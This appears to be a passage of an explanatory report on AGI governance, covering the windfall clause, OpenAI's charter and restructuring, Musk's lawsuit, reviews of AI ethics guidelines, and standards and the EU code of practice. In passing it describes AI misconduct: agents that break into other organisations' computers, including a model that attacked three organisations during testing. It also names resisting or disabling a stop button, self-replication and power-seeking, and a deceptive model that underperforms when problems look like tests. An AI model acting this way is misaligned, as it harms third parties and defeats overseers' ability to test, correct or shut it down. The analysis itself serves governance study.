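How much the company owes is harder to say, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it depends on how rich the world becomes. They calculate that if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. At that level, the important thing is that the rich give at least a small share. Bostrom and colleagues call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. But in the example the economy has grown only by half, to $150 trillion, and 5% of that is less than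 $1,000 per person.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned Bostrom's suggestion into a schedule that works like income tax. A firm that signs promises to donate a rising share of its profits, depending on how large they are compared with the whole world's output. It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Applied to the company in the example, whose profits are nearly 27% of world output, the schedule gives:

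- $13.5 billion from the 1% band
- $2.7 trillion from the 20% band
- $12.5 trillion from the 50% band.

The total is about $15.2 trillion, or $1,900 for each of 8 billion people. Those who had lost $500 would end up $1,400 ahead, and the owners would keep roughly half the total gain. Everyone would benefit substantially, and an accountant could check whether the company had paid.

The clause is cheap to sign early. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that it would cost a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. But the expected cost rises as success becomes more likely, which is a reason to sign before any firm is close to succeeding.

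The clause's proposers concede that taxation might be better overall, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. They reply that a campaigner need only persuade individual firms, not a political majority, and that a firm can send money abroad. The second point is stronger, because a tax on an American company would mostly benefit Americans. They also admit that firms may find ways around the clause. Investors might prefer companies that have not signed, which would put more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. According to the forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the clause could intensify a race if its main effect is to let the winning chief executive choose how to spend trillions. That is a good reason to take the spending decision away from the company, a question the proposers left for later research.

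### Whose ideals, and whose consent

The second half of Bostrom's principle, about widely shared ideals, is harder to put into numbers. The owners in the example could say that respect for private property is such an ideal, while the people who lost their jobs could say the same of a fair share for everyone. An early critique, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, pointed out that people have conflicting interests and disagree about abstract values, and raised the question of how to balance them.

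The vote at Asilomar does not answer this, because support from 90% of a hundred or so invited experts is very little evidence of what 8 billion people think. International human rights treaties have a better claim to represent humanity, as nearly every country has ratified them. But Bostrom and colleagues note that China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. These two countries have the leading AI developers, and the covenant the United States has not ratified is the one that bears most directly on who gets the benefits.

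Some people don't want superintelligence. The common good principle, read literally, allows a company to build it anyway, because a thing can benefit people who object to it. Medical ethics usually rejects that reasoning. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much good the operation would do. But if everyone had a veto, one person could block a system that billions of others want. Bostrom and colleagues also count delay as a harm, since people who might have lived longer with the help of superintelligence would die before it arrived.

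They mostly address the lack of consent through compensation. Compensation works tolerably well for lost wages, but less well for someone who thinks no payment justifies the risk to her children. They also raise the possibility of a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. A company with such a system could obtain everyone's consent, which would then be meaningless.

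The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 106,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". This is more demanding than the institute's own common good principle (principle 23), because a developer would have to win the public's support as well as benefit the public. It still falls far short of giving every individual a veto, and it does not specify who would measure the support or in which countries.

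### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. Under its articles of incorporation, its legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to serve "the private gain of any person". OpenAI went further in its Charter, writing that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another's interests first, as a trustee does for a child who inherits money. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", but promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit.

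In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe, to stay at the cutting edge of AI and to cooperate with other institutions. It argued that it could not influence how AGI affects society by working on policy and safety alone. Its best-known promise is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and start assisting it. But if OpenAI needs to lead in order to do good, it will find it hard to conclude that it should stop competing.

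OpenAI could avoid helping a rival in several ways. It could deny that the rival was "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" or close enough to success. The details were left to "case-by-case agreements", so even if OpenAI were willing to help, it would first have to negotiate. The promise also applies only if the other project gets close "before we do". OpenAI's president declared in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, so the company could now say that it got there first and that the promise lapsed without ever taking effect.

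The promise still had some value because it gave employees and critics a specific commitment to quote. It also addressed the danger that had led Bostrom to propose his principle, which was that developers in a race would neglect safety for fear of falling behind.

OpenAI has since put less emphasis on its promise to step aside for a rival. After Altman published the company's new principles in April 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that OpenAI now seemed less concerned with AGI, and *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) noted that more of the text dealt with power and the present. The new text does not mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. But OpenAI did not formally withdraw the promise, and the Charter was still on its website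 in June, so it is unclear which document governs.

OpenAI also shortened its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions in the annual tax filings where OpenAI, like every American non-profit, describes its mission. In the 2024 filing, the company deleted nearly all of the earlier text, including its references to safety and to freedom from the need to make a financial return. It kept the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", where the older version had just "humanity". The new wording doesn't change anyone's legal duties, but the company removed the parts that a critic could most easily have held against it and kept the part that is hardest to test.

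### The restructuring of 2025

From 2019 OpenAI raised money through a subsidiary that limited investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit was to receive everything above the limit. If a $10 million investment had grown to $3 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received the rest. This arrangement was very close to Bostrom's windfall clause.

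In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. It argued that AGI would cost far more than donors or limited-return investors would provide, and that a non-profit with valuable shares could do a great deal of good. Opponents replied in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that the founders had chosen a non-profit because they thought commercial ownership of AGI would harm the public. They wanted OpenAI held to the plain text of its articles, and quoted its president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the true mission was for AGI "to go well for humanity", not for OpenAI to build it. On that view, needing money to build AGI cannot justify weakening the non-profit that is supposed to make sure AGI goes well.

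OpenAI gave up part of the plan in May 2025 and announced that the non-profit would stay in control. In July, an advisory commission that OpenAI had set up published *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, in which Huerta, Lozano and colleagues (2025) urged OpenAI to go further by strengthening the non-profit's independence and its commitment to safety and accountability. They credited the report to hundreds of contributors and wrote that many of them face the perils of AI "without guarantee of ownership in its promises", which is also true of the girl in Azerbaijan.

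The restructuring went through in October 2025 and removed the limits on returns. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%. New investors have since diluted these holdings to 22.5% and 23.3%.

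Whether OpenAI's restructuring was good for humanity depends on how successful the company becomes. Under the old structure investors were paid first, so a moderately successful OpenAI might have left the non-profit with little. The non-profit now owns more than a fifth of the company whatever happens. But if AGI produces the enormous profits that OpenAI had in mind when it wrote its Charter, the old limits on investors' returns would have sent most of them to the non-profit, and now most will go to other shareholders. The non-profit would therefore be worse off in the scenario that OpenAI's mission is about, although its right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years would restore some of the difference.

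If the company in the earlier example had OpenAI's present ownership, a foundation would receive $9 trillion of the $40 trillion. Divided equally, that would be $1,125 for each of the other 8 billion people, enough to leave everyone better off. But the foundation would not have to divide it equally, and its directors could spend all of it on causes they consider more important.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, let the restructuring proceed on several conditions. One was that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions on safety and security. This constraint is firmer than anything in the Charter, but it doesn't cover how the benefits are distributed. In those decisions, the directors may weigh the mission against profit.

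### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $44 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued the company and its leaders in a California court in February 2024, then brought a new case in federal court that August. He argued that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety and the public, and that turning it into a business violated the terms of his donations. Twelve former employees supported him in a brief that accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots.

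OpenAI replied that Musk, who now owned xAI, wanted to slow down a competitor, and it countersued in April 2025. In early 2018 Musk had proposed taking control of OpenAI, possibly by merging it with Tesla, his publicly traded car company, and he left the board after the other founders refused. This history gives OpenAI's argument some support and makes Musk an awkward defender of its charitable purpose, but his motives have no bearing on whether the company kept its promises.

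When Musk tried to block the restructuring, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. In May 2025 she dismissed some of his claims but let those for fraud and unjust enrichment continue. Before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman from its board. When the trial opened in April 2026, his lawyers wanted to call the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but the judge ruled that Russell could not discuss the risk of human extinction because it was outside the case.

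On 18 May the jury found entirely for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the failed claim at $150 billion. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether a company that gives most of its profits to shareholders works for the benefit of all humanity, and no court has yet decided that question.

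It is unclear who could bring that question to court next. Musk could sue because he had given money. Although OpenAI's Charter describes a fiduciary duty to humanity, an ordinary person can't sue to enforce it the way a child can sue a dishonest trustee. American law generally leaves the enforcement of a charity's purpose to state attorneys general. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case in 2025, and he and Delaware's attorney general answer to the voters of their own states.

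## How do other AI ethics guidelines treat AGI?

Most other AI ethics guidelines published by governments, companies and international bodies leave out AGI. Several of the best known discuss it, but usually in a sentence or a footnote, and seldom with guidance on what developers should do.

### What the reviewers counted

The most influential count of principles in AI ethics guidelines comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) at ETH Zurich. They gathered 84 documents by searching websites that list such guidelines and then Google, and they kept watching for new ones until April 2019. Two reviewers independently labelled the content with themes drawn from the texts, and the team grouped the labels into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility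 (60), privacy (47) and beneficence (41).

The Belmont Report had folded non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, into beneficence, but Jobin and colleagues kept the two apart. They put words such as "safety", "security" and "precaution" under non-maleficence, and "well-being", "peace" and "common good" under beneficence, so the IEEE chapter title "Safety and Beneficence" would span both principles. They suggest that harm gets more attention partly because people generally give bad things more weight than good ones. A simpler reason may be that a company can test whether its software rejects more women than men, but few companies would know how to test whether it helps people flourish. Few guidelines defined the good that AI should do. Private companies tended to mention benefits to customers, while others wanted AI to benefit "society", "humanity" or "all sentient creatures".

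The 84 documents in the review mostly describe harm as discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury. The review also lists less common harms, from lost skills to damaged infrastructure, but not loss of control. This is odd, because the documents included the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's Charter and two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The omission is probably due to the method, since reviewers can easily lose a few passages about AGI when they sort 84 documents into eleven general principles.

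Other reviewers have used similar categories. In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, Ryan and Stahl (2021) added nine documents to 82 from the Zurich collection and listed what each of the eleven principles means for people who build or use AI. One recommendation is that organisations tell governments how their work is progressing and how likely they are to reach particular milestones. This would be very useful for AGI because it would give governments time to prepare. But they list it under "communication", a part of transparency, where someone looking for advice on AGI would probably miss it.

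Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published a larger review in 2023, covering 200 documents and 17 principles. Transparency again came first, followed by a category that combined reliability, safety and trustworthiness, and then justice. They merged beneficence and non-maleficence, so their figures can't show which gets more attention. Their safety category is also so broad that a request for a dependable chatbot and a request for a way to shut down a superintelligence would both fall under it.

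Only one of these reviews looked for AGI specifically. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, searched 27 sets of principles for words belonging to ten topics, one of which was AGI and superintelligence. They used software to find words with similar meanings, and counted a topic as covered if any of its words appeared even once. Most of the 27 sets still did not cover AGI or superintelligence. (From version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* they took only the general principles, so the AGI chapter was not part of the search.)

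In a keyword search, a single passing mention of AGI is enough for a document to count as covering it. The search misses documents that address a related concern without using the term, such as one saying that people must always be able to stop a machine. The same word can also have different meanings in different documents. Zeng and colleagues point out that "self-improvement" refers to AI systems in the Asilomar principles, where it calls for caution, but to researchers in the guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, where it is a virtue.

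In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff (2020) compared a smaller sample of 22 guidelines and looked for what they omitted. He found them through six search engines and databases and a public inventory, taking only documents in English from the previous five years and excluding most company policies and most documents about a single country. He counted an issue as covered only if at least one paragraph discussed it, except in documents so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 of the 22, accountability in 17, and safety, which he combined with cybersecurity, in 16. Only 12 covered human oversight, and three covered the protection of whistleblowers.

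| Review | Documents | How the reviewers sorted them | Category for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | Keywords for ten topics | Yes, and most documents did not cover it |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Themes taken from the texts | None |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Issues discussed in at least a paragraph | None, but he comments on its absence |
| Ryan and Stahl | 91 | The eleven principles of the Zurich review | None |
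| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Seventeen principles | None |

### Did the guidelines really ignore the danger?

The most often repeated claim about AGI and ethics guidelines comes from an early version of Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which covered 21 documents. Hagendorff wrote that none of them discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats", and called this the most striking omission. In the published version, he dropped that sentence and described the omission as justifiable because AGI was "purely speculative", but he still presented it as a fact that the guidelines do not discuss AGI.

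His own sample contradicts him. At least six of the 22 documents discuss AGI or superintelligence:

- OpenAI's Charter is about AGI from beginning to end.
- The Asilomar principles include five on longer-term issues, one of which names "catastrophic or existential risks".
- Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* contains the IEEE committee's seven-page chapter.
- The Beijing AI Principles encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.
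- The European Union's expert group described in a draft how a self-improving AGI might escape its designers' intentions.
- The US government's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* considered fears of superintelligence and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy.

The claim also covers "existential threats", which the Asilomar participants named outright, so stressing the word "malevolent" isn't enough to defend it. That defense would address only concerns like the IEEE committee's, about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal without malice. Hagendorff's rule against counting brief mentions doesn't justify the claim either. The rule makes an exception for very short documents, and by his own word counts the Charter has 441 words, the Asilomar principles 646 and the Beijing principles 766. It also doesn't exclude a seven-page chapter,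 which is too long to be a brief mention.

Hagendorff's table has rows for 22 issues but none for AGI, so the remark probably did not come from the same systematic check as his other figures. More accurately, about a quarter of these prominent documents discuss AGI, one of them mainly to set it aside, and only the IEEE chapter gives developers detailed advice. The share among all guidelines is presumably lower, since Hagendorff picked well-known documents, and the result from Zeng and colleagues also suggests this.

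### How the EU's experts cut their warning

The European document is the most instructive of the six because the group that wrote it published a draft and then changed it. The independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, released the *AI HLEG Draft Ethics Guidelines* for public comment on 18 December 2018. Hagendorff's reference list shows that he used this draft, not the final guidelines.

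The group adopted five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and "explicability", meaning that people can understand an AI system and hold someone accountable for it. It then listed "critical concerns", including covert AI systems and autonomous weapons, and ended with "potential longer-term concerns". In a bold note, the group said this last part had been "highly controversial" among its members, who had not agreed on how much concern these matters deserved.

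The group's examples of long-term scenarios were conscious AI, AI that makes its own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. It wrote that all AI at the time was specialised and that these scenarios might be very unlikely, but that the potential harm could in some cases be very high. It therefore argued that a sensible approach to risk would take them into account and spend money on reducing the uncertainty.

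In a footnote, the group explained what could go wrong with the last of these. An AGI that designs its own more powerful successors "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing guarantees that the goals survive the process. To take an invented figure, if each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the original goals would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving a hundred generations. This example leaves out the possibility that a system could check its successors' goals and repair them. The group concluded that research in this area should follow safety conditions and "the ethics of risk", but did not specify either.

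Some of the draft's general requirements are also relevant to AGI. The group wrote that the more autonomy people give a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. It also wrote that developers must ensure that a system keeps behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". Today's agents have this problem, since they may work for hours before anyone looks at the result.

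The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments on the draft as a whole, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Ó Fathaigh (2019) reported in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the final guidelines followed on 8 April. The final version still has a short passage on longer-term concerns, but it omits the account of how a self-improving AGI might lose its values. AGI appears only in a footnote, listed with superintelligence and artificial consciousness, and the group added that many people consider such things unrealistic. Either the outside comments or the sceptics within the group could have prompted the change.

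The final version has one small improvement, a call for regular assessments of these topics, which is more definite than keeping them "into consideration". The group also attached a list of questions for developers, including whether the system has a "stop button" or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. That question would be of more practical use to a developer of AGI than either version of the passage on long-term concerns, but a developer can answer yes just by installing a button. The IEEE's AGI committee had gone further and asked whether the system would interfere with the button.

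### Beijing, UNESCO, the OECD and the United Nations

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its principles in May 2019 together with Chinese universities, research institutes and companies. Yi Zeng, who had led the keyword study, helped to draft them. That study had recommended long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence. The "Long-term Planning" item in the Beijing principles encourages continuous research on the potential risks of both, and "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature.

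This commitment is clearer than the European one because the principles name AGI in the main text, without adding that many people find it unrealistic. The item is only two sentences long, though, and it appears under governance rather than research and development. It is therefore mostly a task for governments and institutes, and a company training a powerful model could agree with it without changing its practices.

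UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the widest support of any of these bodies. Its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation does not mention AGI. The closest it comes is a remark that in the long term AI could challenge people's special sense of experience and agency, which concerns how humans see themselves, not whether they stay in control.

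Some of UNESCO's general rules would nevertheless matter a great deal for AGI. Humans may choose to hand over control in limited contexts, but the choice must remain theirs. A person should make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or where life and death are at stake. AI systems should not have legal personality, so a company can't blame its model for what the model does. But UNESCO was thinking about decisions people make with the help of AI, such as whether to operate on a patient. Starting to train a system that nobody may be able to shut down could also be irreversible. A person will make that decision anyway, so requiring a human decision doesn't help anyone make it well.

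The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The 2019 version stated that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, including design and testing. That is broader than the ACM's clause on deployment. The revision added that people should have mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour.

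The OECD did not name AGI, but this clause comes close to the IEEE committee's goal of corrigibility. Its trigger is also sensible, since "undesired behaviour" does not require anyone to decide whether a system counts as AGI. A laboratory whose agent starts probing another company's computers would know that the clause applies. However, the OECD assumes that a working mechanism will keep working, whereas an agent like the one in Soares and colleagues' example has a reason to disable it.

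The most direct treatment of AGI connected to the United Nations is a May 2025 report on governing the transition to AGI. An expert panel wrote it at the request of the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents. Jerome Glenn, a futures researcher, chaired the panel, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel urged the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider a global observatory to track progress, a system of best practices and certification, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN should have an agency for AGI.

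These proposals are for governments. Only the certification system would affect developers, and only if countries agreed to set it up and require it. The Council has no power over the General Assembly, let alone over companies. Still, the panel made AGI its subject rather than a footnote, a considerable change from the European group's approach six years earlier.

### Why do most guidelines leave AGI out?

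Hagendorff's answer was that AGI was speculative. He supposed that most guidelines came from people with a background in computer science. He wrote that "real" experts found the idea of strong AI rather absurd, and that those who feared superintelligence were often outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. This was doubtful even then, because Bengio, Demis Hassabis and many other AI researchers had signed the Asilomar principles, and Hagendorff himself acknowledged that significant parts of the AI community thought AGI likely. He also mentioned that the subject could be used to discuss whether some lines of research should be off limits, a use that would suit a sceptic.

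A better argument for leaving speculation out comes from the history of technology. Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, points to studies of earlier debates about risky inventions, in which people's fears and hopes rarely resembled what later happened. Rules may sometimes have prevented the feared harm, but he thinks the mismatch is usually too great for that to explain it. He concludes that regulators know little about what a new technology will bring, and warns that AI might disappoint.

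If Héder is right, detailed rules for AGI written in 2019 would probably have been wrong in many places. For example, the IEEE committee gave advice about hand-built layers of common sense, which language models turned out not to need. But he also describes the Collingridge dilemma, which weakens the case for waiting. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it is too established to change easily. The way to act despite this ignorance is to set up measures that don't depend on an accurate forecast, such as research into the risks, regular assessments, and a list of events that would trigger a review. Each of these was already in at least one guideline by 2019. The argument from speculation is also much weaker now, because agents have broken into other organisations' computers and several companies say that they have built AGI or soon will.

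Others left AGI out because they thought it would distract from harms people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller, in a 2025 study of the split between safety and ethics research, call this the Distraction Argument. The argument is that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to an unlikely catastrophe can't help, say, a man jailed because of a faulty face-recognition system. Critics add that the people who lose most are often members of groups that were badly treated before, and that they have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

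This is a serious moral point, but it depends on the factual claim that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in 2025, in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, people still worried more about the present harms.

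Hagendorff's table offers a rough check on whether guidelines that discuss AGI neglect other issues. The 22 documents in it cover an average of ten issues each. The six that discuss AGI average 10.7 and the other sixteen average 9.8, so the guidelines that made room for AGI don't seem to have omitted privacy or fairness as a result. The six range from four issues in OpenAI's Charter to 14 in the IEEE draft and are too few to prove anything, but they don't support the Distraction Argument.

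In their sample of papers from twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller classified nearly equal numbers as purely about safety (2,874) and purely about ethics (2,959). Safety research had therefore not crowded ethics out of these conferences, although two of the twelve specialise in ethics and fairness, and paper counts don't measure how much funding each field received.

Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, mixed the two subjects. Links between the communities also depend heavily on a few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 300 best-connected authors from a network of 4,564, the share of collaborations that stayed within one community rose by about seven percentage points, to 90.5%. A committee that wants members who understand both discrimination and loss of control therefore has few people to ask. This can't explain why writers left AGI out between 2016 and 2019, before the study period,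 but it may help explain why the omission has persisted.

Roytburg and Miller think that AI ethics and safety researchers need each other, and point to places where their work overlaps. Ethics researchers want to know who is accountable for an automated decision, and safety researchers want people to be able to supervise systems too complex to check line by line. Both need reliable human supervision. If a hospital keeps good records of why its scheduling system turned patients away, an investigator could use them to find out whether the system discriminated and whether it was pursuing the wrong objective. A guideline could therefore cover much of AGI safety by extending duties it already contains.

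The most respectable reason for leaving AGI out is that general duties already cover it. The ACM's task force thought so, and the US government's 2016 report made the same argument. The report said the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. On this view, the best way to prepare for extreme risks is to deal properly with ordinary ones.

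Héder tested how general the guidelines are by replacing "AI systems" with "water boilers" and checking whether the sentences still made sense. "Water boilers should neither cause nor exacerbate harm" does, and so does the OECD's 2019 principle on safety after the same substitution. He inferred that much of the guidance is ordinary engineering ethics that its writers could have borrowed from earlier work. Only a few requirements were specific to AI, chiefly human oversight and the ability to find out the basis of a decision.

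The comparison is apt because boiler rules worked very well. Explosions were common until American engineers drew up a code in 1884, which lawmakers later made legally binding. But engineers could state a boiler's maximum pressure in pounds per square inch, and no similar figure exists for how much autonomy an AI system can safely have. Héder himself notes that people want AI to take over controlling a situation while they keep control of the outcome, and that they can't list every bad outcome in advance.

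The OECD's newer clause would also apply to a boiler, which people can override, repair and decommission. Doing so is routine for a boiler, but for a highly capable AI system it is an unsolved research problem. Asking whether a clause fits a boiler identifies wording that applies to any machine, but it misses duties that are much harder to fulfil for some machines than for others. A general duty can cover AGI in principle without including the guidance its developers most need on how to meet it.

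Many guidelines also omit the general duties that matter most for AGI. In Hagendorff's sample of 22 documents, ten omitted human oversight and 19 omitted whistleblower protection. Anyone relying on general principles to restrain AGI developers would therefore need a guideline that includes these duties.

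## How do technical standards and legally backed codes handle the same risks?

Many of the worries that the IEEE's committee presented as ethical issues in 2016 now appear in documents about risk management. The standards bodies and regulators that write these documents seldom mention AGI. They want a company to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and record the decision. An inspector can check such a record, unlike a promise to benefit humanity.

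### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. ISO designed it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products, so a bank with a customer chatbot and a laboratory training a frontier model would follow the same requirements.

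Estonia's standards body, EVS, explains that the standard follows the pattern of older ones such as ISO 9001, which covers quality management. An organisation examines its situation, gets a commitment from its leaders, plans for risks and opportunities, assesses the risks of its AI, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

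To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the maker of the hospital scheduler would have to consider how the scheduler affects patients, make someone responsible for it, and keep checking the results once hospitals use it. A careful assessor might well notice that patients with complicated illnesses no longer get appointments. But the standard doesn't specify what the scheduler should optimise, or how much harm would oblige the maker to withdraw it. TÜV NORD, a German certification company, contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with technical standards for the design of an individual system. The certificate therefore shows that an auditor found a working routine for managing AI, but doesn't establish whether any particular system is safe.

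ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for how certifiers choose their teams, calculate the length of an audit and suspend or withdraw a certificate, according to the catalogue of the standards retailer iTeh. Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, adjusts the length by percentages for factors such as complicated systems and high-risk uses. A laboratory building AGI would presumably get a longer audit than a bank, but the auditors would spend the extra days on the laboratory's procedures.

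Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. In the summer of 2026, one of its models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The certificate never covered how a model behaves in a test, so the attacks don't make it false, but a customer could easily have thought it covered more than it did.

ISO and the IEC define AGI in ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard that supplies the vocabulary for ISO/IEC 42001. The definition requires only that a system handle a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, which today's leading models easily do. According to a note, people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no requirements specific to AGI, so a company whose system meets the definition has the same obligations as one whose software sorts invoices.

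### American and Chinese guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that follow it should have ways to override or deactivate a system whose results don't fit its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for doing so. NIST also wrote that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage those risks. By including development, NIST went further than the ACM's clause on machine learning.

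NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI is less useful on this point because its list of twelve risks includes help with chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. NIST explained that it included only risks with an existing evidence base and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. That rule was defensible in 2024, but it means NIST can list a new kind of danger only after someone has seen it happen.

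China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, took the opposite approach. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, described a future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. These are nearly the same subgoals that the IEEE's committee borrowed from Omohundro and Bostrom. In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle and wrote that AI must stay under human control.

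So a standards body in China put into its main text what the European Union's expert group had reduced to a footnote in 2019. But the framework is guidance, and a developer who ignores it breaks no rule. It also shares a weakness with the OECD's clause on decommissioning, because requiring human control is much easier than explaining how to keep control of a system that resists it.

### European standards under the AI Act

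Standards can have legal weight in the European Union, where a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards by April 2025 for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The work ran late, which was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the legal duties for high-risk systems. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

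ISO/IEC 42001 has become a European standard, as shown by the "EN" in the Slovenian edition's number, SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, in iTeh's *Information technology* listing. Adoption alone doesn't give a company a presumption of compliance, because the Commission must first cite a standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The standards for high-risk systems concern what people use AI for. For the most capable models themselves, which are closer to AGI, the EU relies for now on its code of practice.

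### The EU code's chapter on safety and security

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the third, which covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act uses this term for a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU's market and can spread widely. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or to consider capabilities as well.

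Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control broadly, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible causes includes misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour". Most of this resembles the IEEE's draft, although the IEEE committee made corrigibility a goal and the code treats the lack of it as a risk.

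An appendix lists further tendencies to look for, including "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have. This fits the incidents of 2026 better than anything in the IEEE's chapter. None of that chapter's three triggers for a special review would have applied to an agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish a task.

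The deceptive model from the earlier example, which does worse on hacking problems when they look like a test, can illustrate the procedure. If its maker had signed the code, it would first have written a framework describing how it manages such risks. The framework would include the points during development at which the maker runs quick tests, and an estimate of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now.

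The company would then identify the risks and write scenarios for each, such as one in which the model plants a flaw in the software that trains its successor. It would test the model thoroughly, using methods that minimise the chance of the model deceiving its testers. The drafters suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most of these evaluations. The company would also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, although a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.

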